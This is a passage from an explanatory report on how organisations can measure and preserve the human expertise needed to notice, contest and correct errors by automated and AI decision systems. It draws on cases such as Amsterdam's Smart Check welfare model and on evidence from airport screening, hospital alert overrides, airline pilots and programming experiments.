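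Sub-postmasters now have to do this again for Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, told Parliament that the Post Office had no information on Capture when he first raised it, so campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. Capture ran from floppy disks, which could become corrupted, and the program had errors. By March 2026 the first Capture conviction had reached the Court of Appeal. The sub-postmaster had already died, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

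### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to find the faults in its system before relying on it. Dutch authorities had already harmed innocent people by using biased algorithms to look for benefit fraud, and the city wanted to avoid a repeat (Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*). Its model, Smart Check, used past cases to learn which new welfare applications needed further investigation. It considered 15 facts about each applicant, not including age, nationality or gender.

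The designers chose a kind of machine learning model that people can inspect. Roughly, it adds up a separate contribution from each fact:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here p is the probability that an application needs investigating, the x's are the facts, and each f is a curve the model has learned. A curve can rise and fall, unlike the single weight that the Dutch police's crime model gave each fact. A programmer can plot all 15 curves and see what raised a particular applicant's score. The city had chosen this open design, so its machine learning system was easier to inspect than Houston's older statistical one, which SAS had chosen to keep secret.

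The city also consulted people affected by the model. The Participatieraad, a council of citizens that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, advised on its design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). Its members could say what an investigation feels like and which questions seem unfair. However, they could only advise, and they could not have learned from their own experience how the model treated different groups.

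For example, if a model wrongly flags 30% of women and 25% of men, a woman who is investigated unnecessarily knows only that she did nothing wrong, which is also true of many men. Somebody would need the results for about 640 women and 640 men to distinguish this difference from chance. Neither a claimant nor an advice worker with fifty clients has those data.

Amsterdam had the data and used them in early tests, which found bias against applicants with a migration background, so the designers changed how much weight different past cases had in training. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city then said that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could judge better than staff which applications to investigate. The city set out to check both claims in a pilot on real applications in 2023.

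Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, Smart Check, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city scrapped it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, contrasts Amsterdam with Rotterdam, which said it had never run code to test whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The journalists could examine Smart Check because Amsterdam gave them several versions of the model and data from the pilot after a public records request.

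Amsterdam could abandon the model relatively easily because it had written down in advance what the model was supposed to achieve and had collected the data to check. Its caseworkers were also still assessing applications, so the city could compare the model with them and go back to relying on them afterwards. If Amsterdam had run the pilot after ten years of automated decisions, its caseworkers might have done worse in the comparison, and the city might have kept a biased model because it no longer had a good alternative.

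But going back to caseworkers did not make the process fair, because it did not address the biases in their decisions that the city had hoped the model would reduce. Another round of changes might also have produced a better model.

### How outsiders learn enough to challenge a system

In the other three cases, outsiders had to acquire the expertise that Amsterdam had in-house. Affected people usually know their own case well, but one case is weak evidence about a system. A single unexplained shortfall could mean theft, a typing mistake or a software fault. Hundreds of similar shortfalls among strangers using the same software are much harder to explain without a fault. Legal aid offices, unions and campaign groups can collect such cases. The ice-cream seller in the benefits office knows only about her own score of 22, but an advice centre that had seen six other seasonal traders with low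 scores that autumn could have guessed what the model was doing.

People challenging a system also need access to it, or to someone who knows it. Courts gave the Arkansas lawyers access to the formula's designer and the sub-postmasters access to Fujitsu's records. In Amsterdam, journalists used a public records law to get access. A contract that lets the buyer inspect a system, or a legal right to an explanation such as the one in the EU AI Act, could provide some of this access without a lawsuit.

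People challenging a system then have to make sense of the information they obtain. The Houston union and the sub-postmasters brought in experts, which is expensive. An organisation that has already fought one case can reuse some of what it learned, such as which questions to ask. De Liban later founded TechTonic Justice, which helps people on low incomes deal with harmful uses of AI. It has since joined Legal Aid of Nebraska and two other organisations in a lawsuit over another algorithm that cuts home care, this time for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities (National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*).

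It is less clear how well these methods work when machine learning makes the decisions and different organisations hold the evidence. A California case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing this. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected each time. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by age, race and disability, which the company denies. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. She did not decide whether the software discriminates, but pooling the applications could give the plaintiffs enough of them to look for a pattern.

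### Errors that never reach a court

Most errors don't lead to a lawsuit. The Arkansas programme covered about 8,800 people in 2018, and its software had miscalculated the care hours of hundreds of people with cerebral palsy, but fewer than ten people brought the first two suits. The others may not have known they could complain, or may have been too ill to try. Without those few plaintiffs and a determined lawyer, the error might have continued for years, and the state's records would have shown only that people had been assessed and received their hours.

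The errors that reach court tend to have large, noticeable effects, such as people losing half their care or being accused of theft. People who were given too many hours of care in Arkansas, or undeservedly high scores in Houston, had no reason to sue. Small losses are also unlikely to reach court, even if they affect many people, because no single person has enough at stake to pay for a lawyer.

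For these reasons, court cases are poor evidence of how often systems make mistakes. They are better evidence of whether people can get a mistake corrected once they notice it, but they probably make this look harder than it usually is, because nobody sues over a wrong score that a caseworker fixes after one phone call.

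## How an organisation can measure who holds expertise

An organisation can test whether its people could notice and correct its system's mistakes, without waiting for a lawsuit to find out, but few seem to do so. Bosch and colleagues used their 18 interviews to build a five-level scale of how well an organisation maintains the skills it needs to supervise AI. Most of the practitioners described a workplace on the two lowest levels, where skills are eroding or nobody manages the risk. A bank that monitors skill loss was one of the few on the third level. Nobody described the top two levels, which the researchers extrapolated from what people said was needed.

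This scale shows a manager whether the organisation is paying attention, but not which people can still do the work, check it or change the system. The manager needs a separate test for each of those abilities.

### Unaided tests of task skill

The most direct test of task skill is to switch the AI off and count how often people get the work right. The difficulty is that a count of ordinary cases has to be very large. Suppose a hospital wants to be able to detect a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, the fall in the Polish study. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of cases it needs in each period is:

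n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 colonoscopies before the hospital introduces the AI and another 820 afterwards. A doctor who does 300 a year would need almost three years for each period, so the hospital can only run this test on a group of doctors. To detect a fall half as large, the hospital would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period.

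A small team can measure expertise with far fewer cases if it chooses hard ones. Suppose nine in ten files at the benefits office are so simple that everyone decides them correctly. On the remaining tenth, a well-practised caseworker gets 80% right and one who is out of practice gets 40%. On the usual mix of files, they would score 98% and 94%, and the office would need about 370 files per period to detect the difference. It would need only about 20 if all of them were hard.

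The office can also pool its results. If all thirty caseworkers decide ten hard files each, the 300 decisions are enough to detect a fall from 80% to about 70% across the office. This figure is rough because decisions by the same person aren't independent. Ten files are still too few to judge any one caseworker.

People remember test files, so the office needs two sets of similar difficulty. Half the staff should take set A first and the other half set B, then swap in the next round, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in skill. Experienced caseworkers should also agree on the correct answers before the office adopts the AI, because ten years later the people writing the answers may have lost the skill being tested.

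An organisation should look at the spread of skill scores as well as the average. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, two populations with the same AI use and the same average skill can have very different mixtures of people. For example, an office of thirty people averages 70% if everyone scores 70%, or if half score 95% and half score 45%. In the second case the office has fifteen good fallbacks instead of thirty mediocre ones, but it needs to know who they are.

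An unaided test shows what people can do when they know they are being tested. A caseworker may score well and still, on a busy afternoon, approve whatever the AI proposes. To find out how carefully people check the AI during normal work, the organisation has to test them without telling them when.

### Seeded errors in ordinary work

A seeded error is a known mistake or danger that someone hides in the work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports have used seeded errors for years because real bombs and guns are too rare for an airport to judge its security staff by how many they find. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect something, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. The screener then checks the bag again without the planted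 image.

The score is the share of seeded errors the reviewer catches. If a caseworker catches 14 of 20, the rate is 70%, but the 95% interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 48% to 85%, so the office can't tell a careful reviewer from one who misses half the errors. The same rate on 200 seeded errors would give an interval of 63% to 76%.

The largest study of how many a fair test needs is by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences in performance, while the rest comes from luck. To estimate it, they split each screener's results randomly into two halves and checked how well one half predicted the other.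 When a test becomes k times longer, its reliability rises from r to:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first six months, 93 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 threats, and ideally over 0.9, which took 357. By the same formula, 20 threats would give a reliability of only about 0.33, so about two-thirds of the variation in screeners' scores would be due to chance. An office can use 20 seeded errors per person to estimate how well the whole team reviews, but it shouldn't discipline anyone based on their individual result.

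Screeners' scores on planted threats also predicted their results in covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had nearly 50% better odds of catching the smuggler. This is good evidence that seeded errors measure a real ability. But screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of smuggled items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

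One reason is that planted images can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate such images for visible flaws, and Buser and colleagues put the unrealistic share at about a third. Tests also become too easy over time. As average scores at the airport passed 90%, the differences between screeners shrank. By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 threats per screener, more than any of them had seen. The airport needed harder images, whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the existing ones.

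People miss rare targets more often than common ones, so planting errors also makes reviewers more alert. This is useful for safety, but a reviewer who catches 70% of errors when 3% of cases contain one may catch a smaller share when only one case in ten thousand does.

#### Catching errors in an AI's work

The screeners in that study looked at bags without any automatic detection of explosives, so they had no automated result to defer to. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to reviewing AI output, in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not catch, and the participants knew that those checks covered only the basics. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence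 that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether they had reviewed the code properly.

Counting their activity would have been no better. People who caught the fault spent about 62% of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who caught it also took nearly twice as long, though some of that time presumably went into the repair.

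The catch rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The result therefore depends heavily on which errors an organisation plants, and it should keep the mix constant to compare one year with the next. A low score may also mean that nobody could have found the error with the information on the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the detectability of errors and the capability of the reviewer as separate conditions. The office can check for this by giving the same cases to its best caseworker with the full file and plenty of time.

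In the benefits office, a seeded error could be an invented claim from a seasonal trader with a score that is far too low. The office should tell caseworkers that such claims exist but not which ones they are, and its software must stop any decision on them before a letter goes out. The office should base its seeded errors on real mistakes where it can, but even then it will test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody has already discovered.

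### Correct and needless overrides

A reviewer could catch every seeded error by rejecting everything, so the test also needs to count false alarms. The airport's system recorded hits and misses but no usable count of false alarms. The experiment that planted changes in Java programs did record them. In code that participants had never seen, 12.7% of the places they marked as faulty were fine, compared with about 3% in code they had written or generated themselves.

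Many organisations track only how often staff override the AI, which counts correct and mistaken overrides together. Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 claims that the AI has scored, 50 of them wrongly, and each overrides 40 scores.

| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong results corrected | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right results changed needlessly | 5 of 950 | 35 of 950 |
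| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 80 |

Caseworker A removes more than half of the errors. Caseworker B adds 30, so the office would do better without B. A caseworker who overrides nothing would leave 50 errors, but a careful reviewer with an excellent system could also have a low override rate.

Hospitals have the most experience of judging overrides, because prescribing software constantly warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors later checked patients' records against published guidelines to judge whether each override had been appropriate. The judges agreed well with each other, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement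 beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

Two studies show that a high override rate can reflect either good or poor judgment. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for drugs whose warnings doctors often dismissed, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. Doctors who ignored most of them were probably right. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78% of warnings about patients with weak kidneys, and reviewers judged only 29% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. Trying to reduce overrides in both settings would have made the first one worse.

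The organisation needs to review a random sample of all cases, because reviewing only the overrides misses the errors that staff accepted. Somebody has to decide each sampled case again without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. The organisation can then calculate separately how accurate staff were when the AI was right and when it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) made this comparison for people checking facts with an AI assistant. Some forms of help made people more accurate when the assistant was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out in the overall score. Showing people only the evidence, without a verdict, improved their accuracy when the assistant was right and did not reduce it when the assistant was wrong.

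An organisation can also use faults in its own software to measure its staff's expertise. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives the staff of its child welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. The county later discovered that a glitch had produced some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

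This is encouraging evidence from real decisions, though many of the wrong scores were only slightly off. The hotline staff had also heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information. Caseworkers who see little besides a score may do much worse. Any organisation that keeps the scores it displayed can repeat this analysis the next time it fixes a bug.

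### Tests of system understanding

A caseworker can be good at spotting wrong decisions without knowing why the system makes them. The organisation can measure how well people understand the system by asking them to predict, explain or repair its output.

Prediction is the easiest to grade. The tester shows the person a file, changes one fact and asks whether the score will go up or down, then runs the system to check the answer. For example, would the ice-cream seller's score rise if she earned the same total but spread evenly over the year? Someone guessing would get about half of these questions right and would have only a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark.

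To test whether someone can explain the system's output, the tester asks why a claim received its score and then checks the answer by experiment. If a caseworker attributes the score to incomplete records, the tester completes the records in a copy of the file and sees whether the score changes. To test whether someone can repair the system, the tester puts a known fault into a copy of it and records whether the person finds the fault, fixes it and avoids breaking anything else, and how long this takes.

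An organisation should use more than one of these measures. In the web-game experiment, a prediction test alone would not have shown how much less the coding-agent users knew about the purpose of their code.

Asking people to rate their own understanding takes less effort but is less sensitive. In the planted-changes experiment by Oertel and colleagues, 18 of 33 participants gave the same rating to the code they had written and the code they had generated, so the ratings partly hid the difference in their understanding.

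### How many people would have to leave

The truck factor is a rough measure of how widely knowledge is spread across a software team. It is the number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before a project was in serious trouble. For a single component, it is the number who would have to leave before no one remaining understood it.

The truck factor is usually calculated from records of who wrote what. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) describes an algorithm that estimates which developers are experts on each file, partly from how many lines they added and how recently. The algorithm then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the files have no expert. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. An earlier study by Avelino and colleagues found that about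 two-thirds of 133 popular projects had a truck factor of two or less.

AI undermines this calculation because a developer can now add code without having written it. Cury and Avelino studied code in which developers had linked to a ChatGPT conversation, and found that an average of 39% of the added code was copied from that conversation. They then simulated how the truck factors of 24 well-known projects would change if ChatGPT had written 39% of the added lines in some of the files. Across five scenarios, covering 10% to 50% of each developer's files, 86 of the 120 truck factors fell, typically by two people, and one rose. The simulation assumes that people learn nothing from lines they copy, so it shows how sensitive the truck factor is to copied code, but not how much knowledge the projects had lost.

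Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that no adjustment can fix the calculation, because a record of authorship is now compatible with full understanding or none. This seems too strong, since Oertel and colleagues' participants found faults in code they had generated about twice as fast as in a stranger's code, so having generated it still indicated some understanding. But Wheeler sensibly suggests that an organisation should count people who can show that they understand a component, for instance by predicting its behaviour or finding where to make a change.

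The same count works outside software. Suppose the benefits office tests four engineers at the software firm, its own thirty caseworkers, and ten claimants and advice workers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | Engineers who can do it (of 4) | Caseworkers (of 30) | Claimants and advice workers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide a hard file without the score | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Predict how a changed fact moves the score | 3 | 2 | 1 |
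| Show that the model misreads seasonal income | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Explain how to contest a refusal | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| Change the model and check the result | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The office could lose ten caseworkers and still have someone who can decide a hard file. If one particular caseworker left, nobody in the office could show what is wrong with the model's scores for seasonal traders. Nobody there can change the model. The claimants and advice workers know more about this fault than the office and the firm combined, so the office would benefit from asking them.

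The office should record names as well as totals, because the same caseworker may be counted in several of the small totals. It should treat the last column as a rough guide, because claimants come and go, and those who agree to take a test probably understand the process better than most.

### Whether people know whom to ask

Expertise is of little use if colleagues don't know who has it. Psychologists call a group's shared knowledge of who knows what its transactive memory. The standard questionnaire for measuring it comes from *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field* (Lewis, 2003). Team members use a five-point scale to rate 15 statements about whether they have different specialities, trust each other's knowledge and work together smoothly. Lewis tested the questionnaire on 124 teams in a laboratory, 64 teams of business students doing consulting projects and 27 teams in technology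 companies, and the results agreed with other measures of transactive memory.

The questionnaire records what people believe about their team, and those beliefs can be wrong even when people are confident in them. The Dutch police officers all knew that the intelligence officers were supposed to explain the crime map, but the intelligence officers could not see why a square had turned red. *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003) also measured how far members agreed about who knew what and whether they were right. Groups with higher combined scores for agreement, accuracy, knowledge and specialisation performed better. The benefits office could measure agreement and accuracy by asking every caseworker whom they would consult about seasonal income, then checking whether that person passed the test.

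AI complicates these scales because people may ask the AI when they would once have asked a colleague. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) suggests that this could weaken a software team's awareness of who knows what. It omits the part of the scale about trusting teammates' knowledge, arguing that trust in an AI is different. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a newer questionnaire, by Akgun and Toker, that extends the scale to people's work with generative AI. The questionnaire measures users' perceptions of the partnership, so a high score might mean that they rely on the AI heavily rather than wisely. A simpler addition is to ask people whom they would turn to if the AI were down, and count how many cannot name anyone.

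### Complaints, appeals and corrections

So far these tests measure what people know. An organisation also needs to measure whether that knowledge ever changes a decision or the system.

The simplest measure is the time from a complaint to a correction. The office should record separately when it corrects the claimant's decision and when it corrects the model, because the first can happen without the second. It should also include open complaints, because if six complaints took two weeks each and four have been waiting for a year, the average for closed complaints is still two weeks. Recording the date of each of the four steps (someone notices the error, shows it, is heard and gets a change) would show where the delay is.

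The office can also count how many people appeal and how many win, but both numbers are easy to misread. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that it will count against them. Suppose two offices each refuse 1,000 claims. The first wrongly refuses 10, and all 10 people appeal and win. The second wrongly refuses 100, but only 10 of those people appeal, and they win too. Both offices have a 1% appeal rate and a 100% success rate, although the second made ten times as many wrong refusals.

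To tell them apart, the office has to check refusals that nobody appealed. If an experienced caseworker decides 200 of these cases again without seeing the score, they should find no wrong refusals in the first version and about 18 in the second. Even if they find none, the error rate could still be up to about 1.5%. The office should check a sample of automatic payments in the same way, since hardly anyone appeals against money they shouldn't have received.

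The share of appeals that succeed has a similar problem, because a low share could mean either that the decisions were good or that the people hearing appeals defer to the score. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends checking that a different person actually re-examines the case. It also lists recurrence as a measure. When the ice-cream seller wins an appeal, the office should search its past refusals for other seasonal traders and count how many it corrects without being asked. A few months later, it should check whether new seasonal traders still get low scores.

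### Switch-off drills

The last test checks whether the office can stop or change the system by itself. In a switch-off drill, managers announce that the model has started making a particular mistake, and nobody may contact the vendor that day. Staff then have to stop the automatic payments, decide that day's claims by hand, correct the fault or work around it in a test copy, check the result and turn the system back on.

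The office should record how long each step took, how many claims piled up, how many manual decisions were right, and each time somebody needed the vendor. It may find simple problems that no test of individual skill would reveal, such as only one person having the password or nobody knowing who may order a shutdown.

Evaluations of such drills for AI in offices are hard to find, so the evidence for them comes mostly from organisations that didn't plan any. A week of working without its program might have exposed the accounting firm's loss of skill while the firm could still reverse its decision. The outages at the customer-support company were in effect unplanned drills.

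A drill can also make an organisation look better prepared than it is. If managers announce the date, the most capable people will make sure they are at work. A one-day drill also can't expose slow failures, such as the accounts that stopped matching months after the software had gone. Where a mistake could hurt someone, as in a hospital, the organisation should run the drill on copies of old cases while the real system keeps working.

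### A minimal measurement schedule

The following schedule adapts these measurements to an office with thirty caseworkers. It combines the evidence above but is not a validated standard. The amounts come from the calculations, while the warning signs are based on judgment.

| When | What to measure | How much | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption, then every six months | Hard files decided without the AI | 10 per caseworker | The average falls by 10 points, or the gap between the best and worst grows |
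| All year | Seeded errors caught and false alarms raised | 20 seeded errors per caseworker every six months | The office's catch rate falls while the mix of errors stays the same |
| Every three months | Random cases decided again without the score, including automatic payments and refusals nobody appealed | 200 | Staff correct few of the AI's errors, or change many right results |
| Every six months | Ability to predict, explain and repair, with the names of those who pass | 20 prediction questions and a few practical tasks | Fewer than three people can do something the office depends on |
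| Every month | Time to correct a decision and the model, appeals upheld, repeated errors | All complaints, including open ones | The office corrects individual decisions but the same error returns |
| Every year | Switch-off drill | One day | Staff cannot finish a step without the vendor |

At half an hour per file, the unaided test would take each caseworker five hours every six months. The seeded errors would take less time. If they made up 3% of the claims a caseworker reviews, as at the airport, the caseworker would need to review about five claims a day to see 20 seeded errors in six months. With 600 seeded errors across the office, the organisation could estimate the office's overall catch rate to within about four percentage points.

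An office that can't take all of these measurements should start with the unaided test and run it before introducing the AI. It can add the other measurements later, but once its caseworkers have used the AI's scores for a year, it can no longer find out how well they worked before they had the scores.

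## Keeping expertise through practice, training and review

If the benefits office finds that its caseworkers are getting worse at deciding hard files without the AI, it has to act. Most proposals make people do some of the work the AI could have done, in practice sessions, in training or while reviewing its output. Few of these proposals have much evidence behind them, and it is easy to confuse two possible benefits, better decisions now and skills that last. A rule that slows reviewers down may prevent a wrong refusal today without teaching the reviewers anything, and an hour of practice may maintain a skill without improving any decisions that week.

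### Which flying skills fade

Airlines have the longest experience of this problem, because autopilots and navigation computers took over much routine flying decades ago. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments and tested them after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become clearly worse at remembering procedures, tracking which steps they had completed, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

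Airline pilots keep flying, but they supervise a machine that does much of it for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator to find out how this affects their skills. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) turned off. None ever practised navigating by radio beacon, the method used before navigation computers.

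The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. While descending to the airport with both aids off, they strayed off course once in 48 attempts. They missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 48 attempts, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. That difference could be due to chance.

The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. Without the navigation computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Their altitude errors when descending by hand had averaged less than 1,000 feet, so the larger errors look more like forgotten instructions than unsteady flying. The pilots also had trouble keeping track of their position, and recognising failed instruments when the experimenters had secretly disabled the warnings.

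About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time with both aids off. How much a pilot's mind wandered with the automation on was related to how well they did the thinking tasks without it. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively involved in supervising the automation, for instance by checking a new course against a chart.

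This is a correlation in 16 people, and pilots who are poor at navigation may be more inclined to daydream. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, although all 16 said they had once had considerable training with radio beacons. Still, the result agrees with the 1971 experiment. If office work is similar, caseworkers who go back to deciding claims by hand will soon remember how to fill in the forms but may struggle to notice what is missing from a file, so the office should spend its practice time on noticing what is missing.

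### What regulators ask of airlines

American rules already treat these skills differently. Casner and colleagues write that pilots who have not flown for almost two years may still fly alone by sight, but those who want to fly by instruments, which demands more thought, may go only six months without flying.

In its non-binding advice on automation, *Flightpath Management* (2022), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, recommends that every pilot be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, and that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. It also advises airlines to adapt their policies to their own aircraft and pilots, and to revise them in light of training and safety data. A working paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, makes the same recommendation about manual flying.

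Even in aviation, the evidence that skills fade is better than the evidence that practice preserves them. The FAA based its advice on studies of accidents and incidents in which poor control of the aircraft's path played a part. Those studies are good evidence that the skill matters, but they can't show that a little manual flying on ordinary flights preserves it. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, recent practice made no measurable difference to how well pilots flew by hand during descent. The experiment couldn't test whether practice preserves the ability to navigate without a computer, because none of the pilots had practised doing so.

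*Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (Ophthalmology Times, 2026) describes recommendations by doctors in London and safety experts at the airline Lufthansa. They want hospitals to set a minimum amount of unaided practice, train staff in simulators where the AI fails, and test staff with unannounced breaks from AI. They also recommend a rule from aviation that anyone who no longer understands what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step until they do.

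One result from Casner and colleagues suggests caution about that last rule. When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle still on, but only 2 of 32 with everything off. The researchers saw a weaker version of this pattern earlier in the flight and suspected the pilots did not fully understand the automatic throttle when using it without the autopilot. A partly automated system may be harder to handle than a fully automated or fully manual one, so people need practice with partial automation too.

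### AI-free sessions and staged access

In a 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, subtitled "No struggle, no mastery", Keren, Desai and West of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia discuss how doctors can still become experts when AI is always available. Singh and colleagues list the article's measures: settings where nobody may use AI, a minimum number of cases trainees must handle before they get access, access in stages, and a rule that people commit to a judgment before consulting the AI.

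Desai explained the reasoning in an interview with Joseph in *Designing for Health*. Recognising asthma in a child is fairly easy, he said, but it takes experience to notice the child who seems to have asthma and doesn't. A trainee who accepts the AI's diagnosis each time will be right about most children, but may never learn to recognise the exceptions.

Access to AI could depend on passing a test rather than completing a minimum number of cases. A minimum is easy to enforce, but people learn at different speeds, and 300 simple claims would teach a recruit at the benefits office very little about seasonal traders. *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), a pilot study of software that drafts doctors' notes, recommends that trainees master note-writing before they use the software, and that they edit every draft it produces. The benefits office could similarly withhold scores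 from recruits until they can decide most of a set of hard files correctly.

Experienced staff also need practice. Cancer specialists interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggested that doctors do a set amount of work without AI, such as outlining the structures on a scan by hand. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

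How often people need to practise depends on how fast they forget. Suppose that an unused skill fades by half every three months, which is within the range Frigerio and colleagues cite, and that each practice session restores it completely. A caseworker who practises once a month will have 79% of the skill just before the next session, but one who practises once a year will have only 6%. If the skill instead takes 2.3 years to fade by half, as in Caosun and Aral's example, a yearly session leaves 74%. An annual refresher could therefore be adequate or almost useless, and the office would have to check its own test results to find out which.

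Nobody has yet shown that AI-free sessions preserve the skills of people who otherwise work with AI. Desai said in the interview that there is no evidence yet for his team's proposals. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured doctors' skill after they had used AI, the Polish study on colonoscopy. Its result is mildly discouraging, because regular unaided work did not clearly protect those doctors' skills. Practice might work better if someone checked the results afterwards and went through the mistakes.

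AI-free sessions don't improve the decisions made during them, unless the AI is worse than the person it assists. Their only direct benefit on the day is that managers can see who is struggling.

### Making novices explain AI-written code

There is better evidence for a training rule that requires beginners to explain AI-written code before they can use it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested whether this rule helps them understand the code better. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of short programming courses who knew the basics of the JavaScript language but had no professional experience with React, the toolkit they had to use.

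Participants had 90 minutes to build a web page on which students could log in, enrol in courses and get a warning if two courses clashed. A third of them worked without AI. Another third could have the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write code and insert it with one click. The rest had the same model, but a window blocked them from inserting its code until they explained how the code worked. A second AI model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5, rejected anything below 3 and asked questions to guide the next attempt. This group had to explain cause and effect rather than just describe what a button did, and needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass.

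Then Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI for everyone and planted a bug in each participant's own program. The page now showed a student as enrolled without waiting for the server to confirm, so the course could vanish when the student reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

| Group | Average score for the finished page | Average building time | Repaired the fault without AI |
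|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 min | 18 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 min | 6 of 26 |
| AI with compulsory explanations | 89% | 65 min | 16 of 26 |

Compulsory explanations raised the repair rate from 23% to 62%. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. The explanations helped people understand the pages they had built but did not make the pages better. The group with explanations still finished faster than the group without AI.

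However, the window showed everyone the same question, "How does it handle state updates?" In React, the "state" is the information that the page currently displays, such as the list of enrolled courses. The planted fault was in the part of the program that handles state, so participants had in effect practised for the test. Of those in this group who repaired the fault, 64% said that the window was the only reason they knew where to look. A fair test of general understanding would have included some faults unrelated to the question.

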